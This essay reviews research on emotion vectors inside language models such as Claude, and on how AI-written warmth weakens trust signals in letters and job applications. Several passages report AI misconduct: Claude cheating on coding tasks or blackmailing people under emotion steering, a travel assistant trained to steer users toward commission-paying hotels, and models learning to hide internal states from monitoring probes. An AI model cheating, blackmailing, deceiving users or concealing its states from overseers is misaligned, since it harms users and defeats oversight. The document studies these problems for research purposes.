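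The model can do that because it can look back at everything in the conversation. In one test, a user wrote that his marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector still differed during the party description, and it was much more active just before the reply if the marriage was going well. The conversation works like the demotion letter the alcoholic posted on his liquor cabinet, which let his shame fade because the letter was there to bring it back. But a message about your mother's illness is unlikely to bring back anything that bears on hotel commissions.

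The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a broader objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that an emotion reorganises how a person processes everything. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. A language model does the same fixed sequence of calculations whatever vector is active, so they think Sofroniew and colleagues have found the model's concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves. On their view, these concepts influence the output as any other feature of the context would. They add that human emotions don't have the consistent signature in the brain that the vectors have in Claude.

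Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of this. They claim only "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional people, and say their results don't show that Claude feels anything. But they question whether persistence is the right test for a system that can look up its own past at every step. For Frank's purposes, neither speed nor narrowed attention matters. A kidnapper only needs to know what his victim will do when she meets the detective. If a concept of guilt reliably came back at that moment and changed her choice, it would protect him as well as a feeling would. We lack evidence that such a concept would reliably come back in Claude.

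What training builds into a model does persist. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, the version that had only learned to predict text. Training it as an assistant had made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less so. The changes followed much the same pattern in neutral and difficult conversations, but were somewhat larger in the difficult ones. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the trained version disagreed more bluntly than the base model. The two versions preferred largely the same activities, except that the trained one consistently liked the unsafe and disloyal ones less. That dislike would still be there next week, but Anthropic put it there through training, and a warm reply doesn't reveal how strong it is.

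### Is it only Claude?

Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that make up Claude, so outsiders have repeated the work on models whose numbers are public. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two small ones, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. The main direction matched human ratings of pleasantness with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, close to Claude's 0.81. The correlations for intensity were lower and depended on which model wrote the stories. They reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma, but stayed at or below 0.21 in both models with stories written by Apertus.

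Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced the first part of the Anthropic study in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including the link between emotion vectors and preferences. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve small models, some of them base models, which have not been trained as assistants. *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, a public dataset, contains all 171 emotion vectors for the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The presence of these vectors in base models fits Sofroniew and colleagues' view that models acquire emotion concepts from human writing, before they are trained to interact with users.

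Van der Ben and colleagues found the same map in many models but did no steering, so their results don't show that the map influences behaviour. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-8B by adjusting three qualities of emotion (pleasantness, intensity and sense of control), and measured its reasoning, safety and performance on multi-step tasks. They report that some emotional states improved both ability and safety, and that the effects didn't simply grow with the strength of the emotion, similar to the effect of anger on Claude's blackmail.

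*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different doubt, that it is circular to explain what a model computes by its emotion representations. Saying that Claude cheated because it was desperate might only rename the cheating. Steering Claude with a direction taken from stories about lost jobs and unpaid rent changed how it wrote code, which partly answers the doubt. But this doesn't show that "desperate" is the best name for what the direction does when Claude writes code.

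### What a probe could tell you about the travel assistant

Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor emotion vectors while models are in use and look more closely when "desperate" or "panicked" readings rise. We can use the programming tasks to estimate how well such a reading would indicate cheating. If 100 runs have "desperate" subtracted and 100 have it added, with cheating rates of 5% and 70%, then 75 runs involve cheating, and 70 of those (93%) had the vector added. So did 30 of the 125 honest runs (24%). If we treat the added vector as a high reading, its likelihood ratio is 93/24, or about 3.9, which is higher than people achieve after talking with a stranger for half an hour.

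That is good evidence when cheating is common. But if an assistant cheats in one conversation in a thousand, the company would find cheating in only about one in 260 conversations flagged by a reading with a ratio of 3.9. Readings in ordinary use would probably also differ less than ones that researchers had pushed to opposite extremes. Some of the highest readings would come from Claude's kindest replies. When a user wrote that he was going to kill himself that night, "desperate" was extremely active throughout a reply that urged him to call a crisis line.

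A monitor for emotions could also miss an assistant that sends you to the wrong hotel because its developer trained it to favour commissions. That assistant may have no unusual emotion to detect, just as a man who doesn't care about you has no strong feeling to hide. When researchers subtracted the internal representation of "nervous" from Claude, it blackmailed people more often and with more confidence.

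In the hotel example, a probe for deception would be more useful than one for emotion. It would need to detect that the model represents one hotel as better for you while it recommends another. Parts of this seem feasible. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who read beliefs from a model's activity and changed its reasoning about other people's minds by altering that activity. But the search for a lasting mood is a reason for caution. A probe trained on invented dialogues about liars may learn to recognise the kind of scene in which people lie, or quirks in how the dialogues were written. It could then score well in testing and fail on real conversations.

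Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Ekman and Friesen thought that people learn to control whatever others watch and comment on, and developers mostly watch a model's text. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that if developers train a model not to express negative emotions, the underlying representations may remain while the model learns to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. The text would then look calmer, and a reader could learn less from it about the model's inner states. If developers also trained the model against the probe's readings, those might become unreliable too.

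The app shows none of these readings. The company that runs the travel assistant could take them only with access to the model's internal activity, and that company earns the commission. If the model's weights are public, as Llama's and Gemma's are, outside researchers can also take the readings.

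## Do readers adjust when warm words become cheap to produce?

The user of a travel app knows that a program writes its messages, but someone who gets a kind email from an acquaintance usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped. Signalling theory predicts that readers will give kind words less weight as chatbots make them easier to produce. The size of this drop should depend on how many senders use chatbots.

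Suppose the man on the train proposes the restaurant by letter. Assume that, as with a warm manner, 80% of trustworthy people and 40% of untrustworthy people write warm letters when they do the writing themselves. Now let a proportion m of both groups leave the writing to a chatbot, which is always warm. The likelihood ratio of a warm letter becomes

$$\frac{0.8(1-m)+m}{0.4(1-m)+m}$$

| Senders who use a chatbot | Likelihood ratio of a warm letter | A 60% chance becomes |
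|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 66% |
| All | 1.0 | 60% |

Going into business with him makes sense only if the chance that he is trustworthy is above 67.5%, so you should accept if a fifth of senders use chatbots and refuse if half do. In this example, untrustworthy people use chatbots no more often than trustworthy ones. A reader who forgets that chatbots exist will put the chance at 75% however many senders use them.

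### When a label gives the chatbot away

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Pranav Khadpe, Kimi Wenzel and colleagues tested what readers infer when they know that AI helped write a message. In their first experiment, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. Other residents harshly criticised the plan, and John sent a text message that either apologised for his own suggestions or blamed the participant's. Half of the participants also saw a label disclosing that AI had helped write parts of the message. GPT-4 had written the whole message, and the wording was the same with and without the label.

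Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John had, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings into a signal-validity score:

$$\text{score for warmth} = \frac{R_{\text{warm}}}{R_{\text{warm}} + R_{\text{cold}}}$$

Someone who answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one gives the message a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. The score is another form of the likelihood ratio. A score of s corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s), so 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 3. The conversion is rough, because ratings from 1 to 9 aren't probabilities.

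The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it, so its likelihood ratio fell to 1 from about 3. The score for blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, which raised its ratio to 1 from about 0.6. The change for blame could have been chance on its own, but the label clearly affected the two kinds of message differently.

In the second experiment, 280 people read a message in which John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. They then rated his warmth from 1 to 7.

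| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were reliable, but the small rises for bragging and blame were not. A general dislike of people who use chatbots would have lowered John's ratings for all four messages. People's explanations for his use of AI also suggest they didn't think badly of him. Of 145 reasons, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 concerned his character. They did think him less competent, rating him 4.09 on average with the label and 4.70 without it.

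Readers who knew about the chatbot therefore behaved much as the theory predicts, treating John's thanks as weaker evidence of warmth rather than as evidence that he was cold. They still rated him about half a point higher for the labelled thanks and apology than for the labelled bragging and blame. That seems sensible, because John chose to thank his friend when he could have bragged, and the label doesn't suggest that a chatbot made that choice.

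A chatbot can also offer sympathy itself, as the travel assistant does. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies of this with 6,282 participants. Language models wrote the sympathetic replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. People rated identical replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. One possible reason is that you can check whether a reply shows an understanding of your problem by comparing it with what you wrote, but you can't check "I feel for you" without knowing something about who wrote it.

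Some participants suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply, and they found that reply less empathic and less supportive. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, a news item about the research, quotes Perry's worry that perceived sincerity may disappear once people assume that AI wrote every message. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were also willing to wait days or even weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once.

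These ratings measure how much people value the belief that someone cares, not whether that belief is correct. Participants who felt that a person had sympathised with them were mistaken, because a model had written the words.

People can also benefit from a reply without believing that the sender cares. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but lost this advantage when people believed they came from AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds the same two opposing effects and adds that people still tend to prefer human empathy. A reader can find a message comforting without learning anything from it about how the sender will behave.

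### When nobody mentions a chatbot

Emails from friends don't usually carry labels disclosing AI use, and a sender who expects a label to count against him has a reason to leave it off. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared labelled messages with unlabelled ones. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be their nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four.

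One group learned nothing about how Alex had produced the email. The others read a short description of chatbots. The researchers then told them that Alex had written every word, that Alex had generated the whole email and changed nothing, or that they could not know which. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness, which the researchers combined into a score with an average near zero:

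| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

The third group's ratings suggest how likely they thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. If an uncertain reader forms a weighted average of the first two impressions, the weight on the chatbot is

$$p = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 - (-0.94)} \approx 0.2$$

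The paper's unrounded figures give 19.4%. The same calculation for people who knew nothing gives a probability slightly below zero, so they judged Alex as if Alex could not have used a chatbot. Yet 46% of the participants had used one to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, the participants guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point. They seem to have known that the practice was common but not thought of it while reading Alex's email.

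It is less clear that people form overly positive impressions even when someone raises the possibility of AI, as Zhu and Molnar conclude. Even if 46% of people sometimes write messages with a chatbot, chatbots may write less than 46% of messages. The participants had done this on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or about 16% of days, and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. Many will also have used a chatbot to edit a draft of their own. Guessing a 19% chance that a chatbot had written an entire email might therefore be reasonable, or even too high, though readers who noticed ChatGPT's style in these emails should have guessed higher. The ratings from the group that knew nothing are harder to defend, because any guess above zero should have lowered them.

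Participants also thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues used chatbots for messages less than other people did (34% compared with 42%). That is unlikely to be true on average, and much of the warm writing people receive comes from those they are close to. The survey is almost two years old, so readers may have become warier since.

### Fifty letters for one job

Employers on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people to do short online jobs, also can't see which applicants used a chatbot. But they have money at stake and many letters to compare, and the site records whom they contact and hire.

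In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score roughly 1.6 million of these applications, including all those from before ChatGPT, on a scale of 0 to 18 for fit. The score combined the answers to nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job or had relied on stock phrases. An application that nearly copied another by the same worker lost its points for customisation.

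Before ChatGPT, workers applied about a minute and a half after opening an advertisement, on average. Even so, the best-fitted applications won jobs nearly four times as often as the average application. A fit score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250.

In April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that wrote an application for them. Applications written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, applications that took longer to write tended to score higher, but among those written with the button, the ones workers spent longest on scored lowest. By the spring and summer of 2024, a fit score one standard deviation higher was worth $14.85 to an employer, down 42%.

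Employers may still have given too much weight to how well an application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a well-fitted application predicted that a hired worker would do the job well. Afterwards, fit no longer detectably predicted whether the worker would finish with a five-star rating, although the time spent on the application still did. This later comparison covered only 1,659 hires, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

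*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the months around the button's introduction, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. It measured how closely a letter was tailored to a job by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the advertisement. After the button was introduced, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and tailoring no longer helped a worker get an offer.

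| Group | Fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks |
|---|---|
| All letters | 52% |
| Letters written with the site's button | 70% |
| Other letters | 36% |
| Employers who had hired on the site before | 51% |
| Employers who had not | 28.5% |

Only about 17% of the letters came from the button, yet workers who wrote their own also lost some of the credit. The formula for warm letters predicts this, because a reader who can't tell which letters took little effort has to discount all of them. Some of the letters written without the button probably came from chatbots, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so workers who wrote their own may have lost less than 36%. The heavier discount on letters from the button suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them.

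Employers turned to the workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, became 22% stronger. As letters became a weaker signal, the advantage shifted to workers with a history on the site, and newcomers had fewer ways to stand out. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hires or wages over these months.

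Reputation may be a poor substitute for informative written applications. Using data from before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could see about a worker, including reputation but not the application or the price, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. They then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

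These employers noticed a change that Alex's readers seem to have missed. Someone who receives a single thank-you note has nothing to compare it with, but a job in the data of Cui and colleagues drew about 51 applications. An employer could see that many of the letters were well tailored, and one who had hired before could compare them with earlier batches.

### How far does the comparison with warmth go?

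The applications on Freelancer.com signal ability and interest in the job, not warmth. Reading the advertisement carefully is part of doing the job well, so a well-fitted application was a small sample of the work, whereas a kind letter isn't a sample of how its writer will look after your money.

Employers also soon find out whether a worker does good work. Friends seldom get a serious chance to betray you, so you have few opportunities to learn that kind letters have become weaker evidence of intent. Readers of warm messages could therefore adjust more slowly than employers did. They also have no published score to check, though they can ask mutual friends.

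Galdin and Silbert's model assumes that job letters worked as a signal partly because able workers find it easier to write a good application. Warm letters would have worked the same way only if people who care found kind words easier to write than people who don't. Khadpe and colleagues propose that readers believe this and take an unaided apology to show feelings strong enough to flow into words, but this leaves open whether readers are right.

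### Do people who feel more write more warmly?

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, compared how empathic people said they were with how empathically they wrote. The 968 American participants completed two standard measures of empathy. Each then had three text conversations of about four minutes with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer.

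Other language models scored the participants' replies. Replies earned points for asking the other person to say more, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to the writer and dismissing feelings. To check the scores, 150 people compared pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one. When two conversations were five points apart, they chose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

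The participants' descriptions of themselves explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores (an R² of 0.004), which is a correlation of about 0.06. In a random pair of participants, the one who claimed more empathy would also be the one who wrote more empathically about 52% of the time.

Participants' opinions of their own replies were hardly more informative. After each conversation, they rated how much they had empathised, shown understanding and encouraged the other person to talk. The most predictive of these ratings explained 2.7% of the variation in the corresponding score. Participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of cases, while the scoring models' ratings were that high in 9%.

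But participants learned the style quickly. Two instructional videos totaling 92 seconds raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, and feedback from an AI coach raised them by 0.98. Kumar and colleagues tried to change only what people wrote, not what they felt. A man who wants a loan from you could also learn in a few minutes to ask how you are coping and hold back his advice, and then write warmly without a chatbot.

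If this pattern holds outside the experiment, readers who trusted sympathetic wording were relying on a weak signal of feeling even before chatbots. There are good reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. People may misjudge how empathic they are, so a questionnaire could miss a real connection between feeling and writing. The participants also knew that they were role-playing with a program, and some may have felt little for a character whose troubles were invented. The score also rewards a particular technique, so a sister who tells you to ring the hospital and ask for a second opinion loses points for unrequested advice, although she may care about you more than anyone else does.

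The experiment also left out the choice to write, which letters may have conveyed better than they conveyed feeling. Kumar and colleagues asked every participant to reply, so the indifferent ones wrote too. After a death in your family, most indifferent people send nothing. Suppose that 60% of the friends who care about you write within a week, and 20% of those who don't. Even a clumsy note then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of caring. If the caring and the indifferent writers are equally eloquent, a beautiful note is no stronger evidence of caring than "I'm so sorry to hear that". Khadpe and colleagues similarly suggest that a stuttered apology may repair a relationship better than an eloquent one.

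A chatbot can weaken this signal too, by making a note easier to send. If 75% of caring friends and 50% of indifferent ones now write, the likelihood ratio of receiving a note falls from 3 to 1.5. A friend who wrote his own note would get less credit too, as the workers on Freelancer.com did, unless he did something a chatbot couldn't do for him, such as coming to the funeral.
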